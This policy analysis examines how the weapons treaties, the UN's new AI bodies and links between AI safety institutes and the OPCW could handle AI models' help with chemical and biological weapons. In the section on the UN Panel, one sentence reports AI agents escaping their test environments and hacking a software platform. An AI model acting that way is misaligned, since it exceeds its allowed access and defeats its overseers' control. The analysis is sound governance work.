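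The members themselves have spent much less time on AI in their formal talks. Guthrie's daily reports on the February 2026 session describe long arguments about how a science mechanism should work but no debate on AI. In August the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, raised AI in his opening remarks. He warned that a gap could open between new capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them, and said closing it was "precisely why our work here matters". The delegates then went back to the draft text. CBW Events reported that members had submitted only one working paper for the August session by the time it opened, an Iranian paper on attacks against medical and biological facilities. AI may have come up in the closed consultations, where much of the bargaining took place.

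### President Trump's verification proposal

The most prominent proposal on AI and the BWC came from the United States. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had shown little enthusiasm for the subject since. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

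A month later the proposal was less specific. In its statement to the First Committee, the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the convention, but did not describe any of the tools.

American officials gave their fullest explanation on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event in Geneva on the day of the BWC's annual meeting. Russian objections had reduced that meeting to a single day of procedure, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The event's flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three discussion questions, the first of which was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries complete their annual reports,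 flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate attacks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These uses are sensible, but only some have much to do with checking whether a government is keeping its promises. When DiNanno discussed verification at the end of his speech, he did not connect it to AI.

According to The Trench, the speakers avoided a non-governmental organisation's questions about how to establish that such a system worked and preserve confidence in it. The United States also submitted no working paper on the proposal to the Working Group, where members could have negotiated over it.

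Experts disagreed about how much the missing detail mattered. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged BWC members to stop analysing the details and use an unexpected political opening. Guthrie thought DiNanno's presence showed how much political attention the idea was getting. The Trench concluded that the president had no concrete system in mind.

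The later record mostly favours the sceptics. In February 2026 Guthrie reported a clear consensus for setting up a new group on compliance and verification in 2027, and the United States took part in discussing what the group should cover. This is some movement from a government that had long blocked verification, although the members had put the subject back on the agenda in 2022, well before Trump's speech. The United States wanted the group to concentrate on the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have, while many other delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the United States questioned the phrase "legally binding". Guthrie's reports on the two sessions record no American attempt to turn the AI system into treaty text.

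The proposal also has a practical problem, because even better software could only analyse the information it received. BWC members have no duty to admit international inspectors to their laboratories, and about two in five submit no annual report. AI could translate and compare the reports that are submitted, and perhaps search scientific publications for inconsistencies, but a government with a secret programme would leave that programme out of its report. A country that distrusted the United States might also distrust a US-built system.

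Even a successful system of this kind would only partly address the danger that AI companies test for, because it would mainly check governments. The companies' tests are largely about private individuals and groups who get help from a model. Screening DNA orders is the clearest overlap, since it could stop such people from obtaining material.

### The December 2026 session

The BWC Working Group opened its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI and other innovations were making the destructive power of biology more accessible, and urged delegates to agree on their report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Guterres also pointed out that the convention has no permanent body to assess scientific developments and no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief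 warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported.

By the end of August, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, but disputes remained over issues such as funding, the role of consensus and legally binding verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference that created the group, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

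The most important part of the draft for AI is the proposed science mechanism. A committee of up to 25 experts would work alongside a larger review group, which would report to the members every year. Temporary groups could study particular subjects, much as the OPCW's group studied AI. The experts would serve as individuals, not as government representatives.

Whether this would work for a technology that changes every few months could depend on the details. In February some delegations wanted only the treaty's review conference, which meets every five years, to be able to set up temporary groups. Others feared the mechanism would then be unable to respond to events. The Working Group can only recommend the mechanism, and the 2027 review conference would have to adopt it. The chair warned in August that if that conference merely started a further process, members might have to wait until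 2032 to put the decisions into effect.

### How far a treaty can reach a developer

Neither convention gives an international body authority over private AI developers. The OPCW and the BWC's meetings can act only through member states. Inspectors can enter a chemical plant because the CWC specifies which facilities companies must declare, which chemicals count and what inspectors may do. The CWC has no equivalent rules for software, so members would have to agree on them. They would also have to decide what inspectors should look for in an AI model, a question that developers and AI safety institutes are still struggling to answer.

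Near-universal membership also helps less than it first appears to, because only a few countries are home to frontier developers. The treaties' influence on those companies depends mostly on the US and Chinese governments. If either decided not to regulate its developers, the other members could object but could not regulate those companies themselves. Membership matters more for models with published weights, since governments everywhere would need laws against misuse and the means to enforce them. Many governments are poorly prepared for this. Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, note that a large share of countries have no national oversight of research that could be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes.

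The general purpose criterion has a related limit. It would probably cover a model built specifically to design weapons, but a general chatbot has millions of legitimate users. For a chatbot, the criterion doesn't specify how much help with chemistry is too much, or whether a filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous questions is good enough. Someone would still have to settle those questions by testing the model.

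The main advantage of the treaties is that companies can't cancel the duties the treaties place on governments. A government that wanted to regulate its developers could cite its existing obligation to prevent biological weapons from being made on its territory, and other members could ask what it had done to meet that obligation. For now, though, those members would have no regular scientific advice on AI under the BWC and no right under either treaty to see the developers' test results.

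## The view that AI needs a forum of all UN members

AI safety institutes learn what developers choose to show them, and members of the weapons treaties can reach a developer only through its home government. Most countries therefore depend on a few others for protection against a danger that could affect them all, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. Supporters of a universal forum conclude that every government should have a say in how much risk is acceptable, and that only the United Nations gives all of them a seat.

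The case for including every country is practical as well as a matter of fairness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of forty experts, estimates that the United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15 per cent. It cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Poorer countries also have fewer means of coping with misuse. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data, so a filter that works well in English may fail in other languages. The first government to notice such a failure may have no one to report it to.

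Governments have become more interested in AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the Assembly's main debate in September 2026 raised AI, up from five four years earlier. In 2024, China's ambassador called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that governments and the public would lose influence over AI if it kept advancing without common rules (UN News, 2026).

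For chemical and biological weapons, though, nearly every state already belongs to the CWC and the BWC, which have about as many members as the UN. The UN can add a place to discuss AI as a whole, including with India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which are outside the NPT. Whether it does depends on what governments have allowed its new AI bodies to discuss.

### The proposals of 2024

In 2023 Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They wrote that AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone", according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). They called for a scientific panel to brief countries on emerging risks, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change,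 which assesses climate research for governments.

The advisers did not recommend an AI agency with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they thought governments might need an institution to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Their caution was reasonable, since nobody can measure how much a model helps with a weapon the way nuclear inspectors can measure uranium. But someone would have to decide when the risks had become serious enough to justify an agency. The scientific panel governments later created may assess risks but not prescribe policy, so it can't advise them when to create one.

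A few days after the advisers reported, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a set of commitments on subjects from peace to finance. The Pact covers weapons and civilian AI separately. In the chapter on peace and security, governments promised to strengthen measures that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, and to keep assessing the risks of military AI. In an annex, the Global Digital Compact, they set out their plans for governing civilian AI and decided to create the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

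### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments took another eleven months to agree how the two bodies would work. They adopted the rules by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The rules are in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

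The Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. It has two members each from the United States and China, and one each from Russia, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these six countries, only the United States belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, so the Panel brings in expertise from countries outside the network. The earlier consensus on the Panel ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved it with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

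The Panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It does not test models, and the resolution gives it no right to see companies' test results. In its first report, the Panel complains that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, scientists and others. The United Nations says it is "not a regulatory or enforcement body". The resolution lists seven topics for it, including safe and secure AI, human rights, shortages of skills and computing power, and open models, but none of the seven mentions weapons. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its required outcome was a summary by two co-chairs, which does not bind any government.

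CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes how the planned outcome of the Dialogue became less ambitious with each draft. One draft called for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and the next replaced it with a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Those could include weapons misuse if enough governments wanted it and none insisted that it was a military matter.

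### Where the military limit falls

That last condition matters because the resolution's preamble limits the work of both bodies "to the non-military domain". Governments widened this limit as they negotiated. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied the phrase only to the Compact's own commitments. The third draft, from 24 June 2025, explicitly confined the resolution to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. By 17 July, the limit in the United Nations text also covered everything the Panel and the Dialogue would do.

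The resolution doesn't define "military", which makes some cases hard to classify. If a terrorist asks an ordinary commercial chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, for example, this is not "artificial intelligence for military purposes" on a plain reading, because the chatbot is a civilian product and the terrorist belongs to no army. The Dialogue's topic of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is broad enough to include the case, but UN diplomats who deal with weapons mostly work in other committees, under other mandates.

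In July 2026, the Panel interpreted its mandate as excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technology "to the extent that they concern military domain". In the same chapter, it listed malicious use by non-state actors among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It wrote that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Elsewhere it mentioned that advanced models might help private actors with "biological or other threats". It did not discuss nuclear or radiological weapons separately.

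The Panel therefore treats terrorism as within its remit and government weapons programmes as outside it. This is a sensible reading of an awkward text, but the evidence is hard to separate this way, because a model's score on a virology test is the same whether its eventual user is a terrorist group or a military laboratory. A government could also object that a finding reveals something about state programmes, and the Panel would have no clear definition to use in its reply.

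The disarmament bodies don't fill the gap. In the First Committee, states have voted on military questions such as the UN draft on AI in nuclear command systems. The BWC and the CWC ban the biological and chemical weapons a terrorist might use and require governments to act against them, but their members have not agreed on any rules for AI models. In the title and opening of a June 2026 paper, Russia treats military AI as a subject for separate discussion (Russian Federation, 2026). France instead went to the Security Council, where it argued in September 2026 that AI was making chemical and biological expertise more accessible, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

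A civilian model that helps a terrorist make a weapon therefore falls partly under the digital bodies and partly under the disarmament bodies, and no government has formally assigned the whole problem to either. The Panel can study the model's abilities, and the treaties govern the weapon, but neither can require the developer to do anything.

The Panel could still do much more under its present mandate. Resolution 79/325 lets it issue briefs on any subject it thinks necessary, and it has already moved quickly on one security problem. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September 2026 the Panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked a software platform two months earlier. The Panel could also issue a brief on chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups without new permission. That subject was not among the examples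 of future briefs it gave in July, though it said the list was incomplete.

### What all members could usefully decide

A forum of 193 governments is a poor place to examine how a model helps with a weapon, because some delegates would represent states that others suspect of having secret weapons programmes, and a detailed finding could help those programmes. The Panel faces the same problem because its reports are public. If evaluators withhold the details, most members will still have to rely on summaries from the United States, Britain or the companies, which they wanted to avoid.

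The better argument for a universal forum is that governments could use it to debate how large an increase in the chance of an attack is tolerable. Unlike whether a model raises that chance, this is not a technical question, and governments could discuss it without seeing the test questions. Anthropic and OpenAI currently answer it for everyone when they set their thresholds. Governments could also agree on what a developer must tell a country whose citizens have found a way around the developer's filters, or on what tests should come before anyone publishes a powerful model's weights, since publication affects every country at once.

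Such rules would still need specialists to apply them and home governments to enforce them. The Panel itself proposes something more modest than putting the UN in charge. It calls a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks among developers, governments and scientists, alongside the AI summits, the institutes' network and other venues.

### The November 2026 vote

In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The draft would confirm the UN as a place for countries to discuss how civilian AI can serve development, and it also dealt with support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to the UN figures in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*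 (2026) gives 42 abstentions and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented AI as a technology for everyone. He said the resolution's supporters were countries that wanted to build their digital future without taking orders from a few states and corporations. Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, reported for Russian state media that the resolution's drafters stressed that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen countries or companies. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making the technology and setting its rules. Mexico also voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

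Opponents mostly objected to the draft rather than to the idea of a universal forum. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union's objection, which Ireland delivered, was that the text broke with something governments had already agreed and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain cited the lack of consensus. Russia denied that it was duplicating existing processes. Chumakov accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions.

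The result doesn't reliably show how many countries want the UN to lead. Some may have been voting on Russia as much as on the text, and the 57 opponents included governments that had accepted the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in 2025. American opposition probably extends beyond Russia and this text, since the United States voted against the Panel in February. Even so, only 79 of the 193 members supported the draft, even though it left out military AI.

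Zambia's reason for abstaining bears most directly on the case for a universal forum. Zambia said nobody had secured the money for developing countries, especially the least developed, to take a meaningful part in the 2027 Dialogue. Under Resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General is to support the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources. The resolution also encourages voluntary donations from states, companies and foundations, including for travel. A country that can't afford to send someone who understands the subject can't take a meaningful part, even if it has a seat. If frontier developers or their home governments pay for the travel, the forum will also depend on money from those it is supposed to hold to account.

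The Assembly can revisit the rules when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. One sentence would be enough to state that the ban on military subjects does not cover terrorists' misuse of civilian models. Governments would have to agree on that sentence after a year in which the consensus behind the Panel and the Dialogue broke down twice.

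## The view that existing institutions should be linked

AI developers and safety institutes are usually the first to learn that a new model can help with weapons, but they are often badly placed to judge how much the help matters. Suppose a tester finds that a model plans the production of a toxic chemical better than most chemistry graduates could. This is much more alarming if earlier attackers failed because they planned poorly than if they failed because they could not get the ingredients or handle them safely. People who have inspected chemical plants and investigated real attacks are more likely to know which it was, and many of them work for the OPCW or for the national offices that deal with it. But these people have no right to see a model before its release and little experience of testing one.

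Supporters of a link would have AI testers and treaty officials keep their present jobs and share their findings with each other. Testers would learn which steps in making a weapon most people fail at, so that they could measure how much AI models help with those steps. Treaty officials would learn what new kinds of misuse to look out for. Most versions of the idea need no treaty amendment or new agency, which is an advantage given the OPCW's budget crisis.

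### What a link could consist of

Sofi makes the most demanding proposal, which would require every frontier developer to submit its CBRN evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to assess them, instead of choosing what to put on a company blog. He does not name the body. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, offers one model for it. Within six months, federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI, including for weapons of mass destruction, similar to the US Department of Energy's grades for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks, and could see the failed tests and awkward drafts that a company might leave out of a summary. But the examiners would answer to one government, and other countries would still need a way to get their findings.

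Sofi also wants a durable channel between developers and the OPCW, whose contact so far has been occasional. In April 2024 the OPCW's Director-General met ten outside experts on AI, and *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among those involved. A standing channel would need a named contact on each side, agreed rules on secrecy, and meetings even when nothing has gone wrong. The OPCW may already have a suitable contact in its AI adviser, a post whose creation Korczynski (2026) welcomed on Germany's behalf in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*. But he was talking about using AI to search the organisation's own data, so the adviser's duties would have to expand to include contact with developers. The European Union (2026) asked for outside experts and civil society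 to have a part in the OPCW's work on AI, which could bring in developers too.

A less exciting but possibly more useful proposal is to set up national contact points. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), by a group of experts from several countries, recommends that each government name an official technical contact for other governments on AI and biology, and another to connect its own security, health and AI agencies. A scientist with an urgent finding would then know whom to call.

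A government could also include staff from its AI institute in its delegation to a treaty meeting, where they could brief the other members. It needs nobody's permission. Something similar has happened at the AI summits. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Paris in February 2025 for policymakers, biosecurity experts and model developers. NTI, which held the workshop with RAND, says one goal was a shared understanding of the point at which AI poses an unacceptable biological risk. If the same experts had met at a BWC meeting, member states would have been present.

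Shared test standards would make the findings easier to compare. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) told the American standards agency that developers and evaluators had not yet agreed on best practices for testing models' dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology. The institutes' network has since published general guidance on testing. Treaty experts could identify the hardest steps in making a weapon and help design harmless tasks that require the same skills. The institutes could then run those tasks on models from different companies. Part of the standard would need to be confidential, because a precise list of the hardest steps would also interest attackers.

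The last proposal is to borrow verification methods from arms control. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arrangements, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the OPCW, the BWC and the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals. They conclude that inspection powers have been vital to the IAEA and the OPCW, and that the lack of them has undermined the BWC. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite being a party to that treaty, until defectors exposed it. Some of the verification methods have an obvious counterpart in AI. For example, START I stationed foreign inspectors permanently at certain sites, where they checked every vehicle big enough to carry a controlled item, and an examiner posted inside an AI company would do a similar job.

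Arms-control inspection methods carry over only partly to AI, because an AI model, unlike a missile, can be copied and sent over the internet. Inspectors could check that a developer had run its tests, kept its filters on and secured its weights, but they could not establish that no dangerous model existed elsewhere. The methods therefore suit a modest agreement about the conduct of known developers much better than a ban on certain models.

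### What developers already have to report

Developers already have to give governments some of this information. The main rules differ in how much they require and in who receives it.

| Rule | Status | What developers provide on CBRN risk | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Binding law; the code is a voluntary way to comply | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with an assessment of CBRN risk | The EU's AI Office |
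| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public |
| | | Summaries of risks from models in internal use, and reports of critical incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | A safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state government |
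| US pre-release access framework | Voluntary | Nothing specific; the founding order covers hacking ability | Federal agencies |

Sofi writes that none of the three laws specifically addresses the companies' weapons evaluations, which seems too strong. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The EU code, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, lists CBRN among four risks that signatories must always assess. Sofi is right, however, that no law sends the evaluations to specialists in these weapons.

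The EU's AI Office probably receives the most information from developers about their models. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must normally send the office its report on a model before release, with more detail than it publishes. The office must keep the report confidential, though the AI Act allows it to share confidential material with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. The Act makes no similar provision for treaty bodies. The EU is also not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, although all its members are, so even if the AI Office wanted to share information with the convention's organisation, it would have to work through a national government.

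California receives less information. Its law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those incidents mostly involve actual harm or a loss of control, so a bad result in a chemistry test would at most appear in the published summary, from which the developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security.

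The executive order behind the American federal framework for testing AI models does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although the framework could have been the natural place for CBRN tests. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) reported in August that the finished tests also measured hacking, and that a White House official gave no details of how the government would report the results. The framework was still secret in September, according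 to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

It may also be less voluntary than it looks. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that developers now need the government's approval in practice. If so, Washington has far more power over American developers than any treaty body does, and could extend that power to chemical and biological risk. In October the White House and several leading companies added a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation.

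The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had prompted the American order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Officials can evidently get access to a company's model when they are worried enough, but nobody has yet used that access to bring in weapons inspectors.

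### A hypothetical finding on chemical weapons

To see what a link would change, suppose a developer gives early access to a new model to a government AI institute in a country that belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The institute runs an uplift trial with harmless tasks and concludes that the model would give real help to someone making a chemical weapon.

The developer and the institute both learn of the result almost at once. The developer can retrain the model, add filters or postpone the release. It can also tell anyone, unless national secrecy or export laws forbid it. The institute has less freedom because it got access on conditions. Under the American order, for example, such access is expected to come with rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. An institute that accepted such terms without an exception for public safety might need the developer's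 consent to warn anyone outside the government.

An institute can normally report to its own ministry under the country's rules for official secrets. If the testers drew on secret weapons research, they may have to classify the report from the start, and some of the developer's engineers may be unable to read it. Ministers can alert the police and the intelligence services, and can ask the developer to wait. Whether they can compel it to wait depends on national law.

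Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) must have a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The explanatory text of India's law, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, gives the authority the tasks of collecting data, checking declarations, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information. A national authority's staff know the chemical industry but may never have met anyone from their country's AI institute. In Britain, the institute belongs to the technology ministry and the national authority to the energy ministry. The CWC does not require one to tell the other about a test of an AI model, so the result could easily never reach the national authority. If it does, the authority can't regulate the model, but it can ask chemical suppliers to watch for particular orders without telling them why.

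**From the national authority to the OPCW.** The CWC requires countries to declare chemicals and facilities, not AI models, so the government could decide not to report the finding. If it does report it, it chooses the level of protection. The three levels in the OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) are Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The highest is for information whose disclosure would seriously damage the convention, national security or commercial secrecy.

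Under the CWC's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, OPCW staff may see confidential material only if they need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A country also gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. That delay hardly matters for a factory, but an AI developer might release its model within those 30 days. The OPCW would therefore need staff cleared in advance, which is one of the better arguments for a standing channel.

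Once the right people have the report, they can judge whether the model helps with a step that has held attackers back. They can add to the list of warning signs that the OPCW's working group on AI has recommended, and advise laboratories on what to prepare for. With the government's consent, they can alert other national authorities in general terms. They can't order the developer to do anything or demand to see the tests. If a British institute had tested an American company's model, it could be unclear whose consent was needed, because the annex lets the state "to which the information refers" decide on release, and both governments could reasonably claim to be that state.

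The message can become less detailed as it is passed on. The institute needs full transcripts, but ministers need only the conclusion and how sure the testers are. The national authority needs to know what to watch for, and the OPCW could often make do with the type of help and the warning signs. Perhaps a few dozen people in the whole chain would need to know that the model was dangerous, and most of them would never see a dangerous answer.

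### The same finding on biological weapons

If the finding concerned a biological weapon, the first two steps would be the same, but the ministry would then have no equivalent of the OPCW to tell. The BWC's small support unit has no mandate to assess a threat, and the convention has no system like the OPCW's for protecting secrets. Negotiators drafted a strict one for the failed verification protocol and made a director-general responsible for it.

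The government could describe the finding in a working paper or its annual report, but every other member could then read it. It would more likely tell a few allies privately and warn its own health agencies and the companies that make synthetic DNA. If members adopt the proposed science mechanism, its experts could receive a summary. IAP's trial meeting in Trieste is only a partial precedent, because it is much easier to arrange a discussion of trends than to handle a secret test result. For now, a link with the BWC could carry little more than general warnings.

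### Can the recipients keep a secret?

The objection that worries specialists most is that every extra recipient of sensitive information could leak it. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* advises governments to identify, classify and secure anything, including software, that could help someone plan a malicious act with nuclear material. By the same standard, the questions that get dangerous answers out of a model should hardly be shared at all.

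As supporters of a link can point out, a warning does not need to contain the questions, but an expert who has to judge whether the help is real will want to read at least some of the answers. The safest solution is probably to bring the expert to the material. Inspectors already work this way. Under the OPCW's policy, a chemical plant may keep its process diagrams and customer lists on site, where inspectors can read them but not take them away. In the United States, a nuclear company can ask the regulator, the NRC, not to send particularly sensitive documents to the IAEA. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate, and can have IAEA inspectors read the documents at an agreed place. An OPCW chemist could likewise read transcripts at the AI institute and leave with an agreed conclusion.

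The second worry is that inspections could expose trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed method of verifying the BWC because it might reveal proprietary information. To prevent this, the IAEA must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and the OPCW must weigh possible damage to a commercial firm when it decides what is confidential. An AI developer would also risk less than a chemical company does, because the result of a weapons-related test reveals little about how the developer trained its model, whereas a process diagram can reveal a good part of a chemical company's business. Details of a developer's filters are more sensitive, since both competitors and attackers could use them.

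The two inspectorates differ more in whom they share information with. The IAEA's standard agreements limit detailed information to staff who need it and to its 35-country Board of Governors. The OPCW routinely gives all its members one another's declarations, because each is entitled to assurance that the others are complying. A country can mark its declaration as secret but can't keep it from the other members. A government should therefore never put an AI finding in a declaration. It could submit the finding separately, since the CWC does not require the OPCW to circulate such voluntary reports.

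The sanctions for leaks are weaker than a company would like. The OPCW's Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears disputes between a member state and the organisation. But the CWC protects the OPCW from liability for its employees' breaches, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not recover its losses from the organisation. Chemical companies are subject to the same rule, but they had little choice once their governments had joined the treaty. Developers could refuse to join a voluntary channel, which is a practical argument for making disclosure compulsory.

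Governments are as nervous about disclosure as companies are. In a statement to the IAEA, Iran called the public release of classified information about a country's nuclear activities a highly sensitive matter that touches on national security. Any government whose test relied on secret weapons research would feel much the same. It could write a less sensitive version, as the CWC already expects the OPCW to do with inspection reports before sharing them outside the organization. But readers would then have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. In 2003 the United States presented the Security Council with intelligence on Iraqi weapons that proved to be wrong, so some governments will want more than a summary.

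Some treaty members may want the weapons the treaties ban, as some have in the past. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the BWC, and Syria used chemical weapons after it had joined the CWC. If such a government saw a report that an unreleased model was unusually good at some part of weapons chemistry, it would know which company to steal the model from. Restricting the report to a few cleared OPCW staff reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the staff come from member states and a government could put pressure on its own citizens.

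The danger is smaller when the model is already public, since a government can then test it itself. Goldsmith (2026), in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the United States should not rule out exchanging intelligence even with China about open models that could help with biological weapons, because a terrorist who used one would threaten both countries. His argument is persuasive for models that anyone can download, but much weaker for one that exists only on a company's servers, because a warning might reveal an ability that rivals did not know about. A sensible rule would be to tell a few people before release and many more afterwards.

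Even a well-protected link would not oblige anyone to act on the information they received, and it would depend on officials who have had little reason to talk to one another. A government could test the link by sending an invented finding about a fictional model from its AI institute to the OPCW in The Hague and timing each step. The OPCW's working group has already recommended similar exercises for automated laboratories. The test would put no real secrets at risk, and it would show whether a warning could arrive before a model went on sale.

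## The view that international control should stay limited

A UN forum, a bigger role for the weapons treaties or a standing channel from AI institutes to the OPCW would each give international officials a larger role in AI. The US government rejects international control of the technology. Some developing countries want global rules but fear that rich countries will use safety as a reason to keep the technology for themselves. Some in the disarmament field object that the weapons treaties have older problems to deal with first.

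### The American case for national control

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that sweeping regulation encourages centralisation, which stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

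In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that fear had kept countries from making full use of nuclear power for decades and could do the same with AI. He said that policy focused on speculative risks also protects established companies from competitors. In his view, because governance should serve the needs of particular people, "it must be local", and lawmakers should build on existing law to write rules for specific uses and industries.

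Kratsios did not mention chemical or biological weapons in either speech, but his reasoning extends to them fairly easily. A national government can examine a developer, classify what it finds and order the company to act, and voters can remove that government if it does the job badly. An international body needs its members' consent to do any of this, and some members may be the governments that most want to misuse the findings.

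The United States prefers working with like-minded nations to working through the UN, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered partners American chips, models and data centres, with loans from US agencies and volunteers to help install them. The Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes two agreements from the same summit, the Pax Silica Declaration on securing the supply of AI hardware and a partnership between the United States and India.

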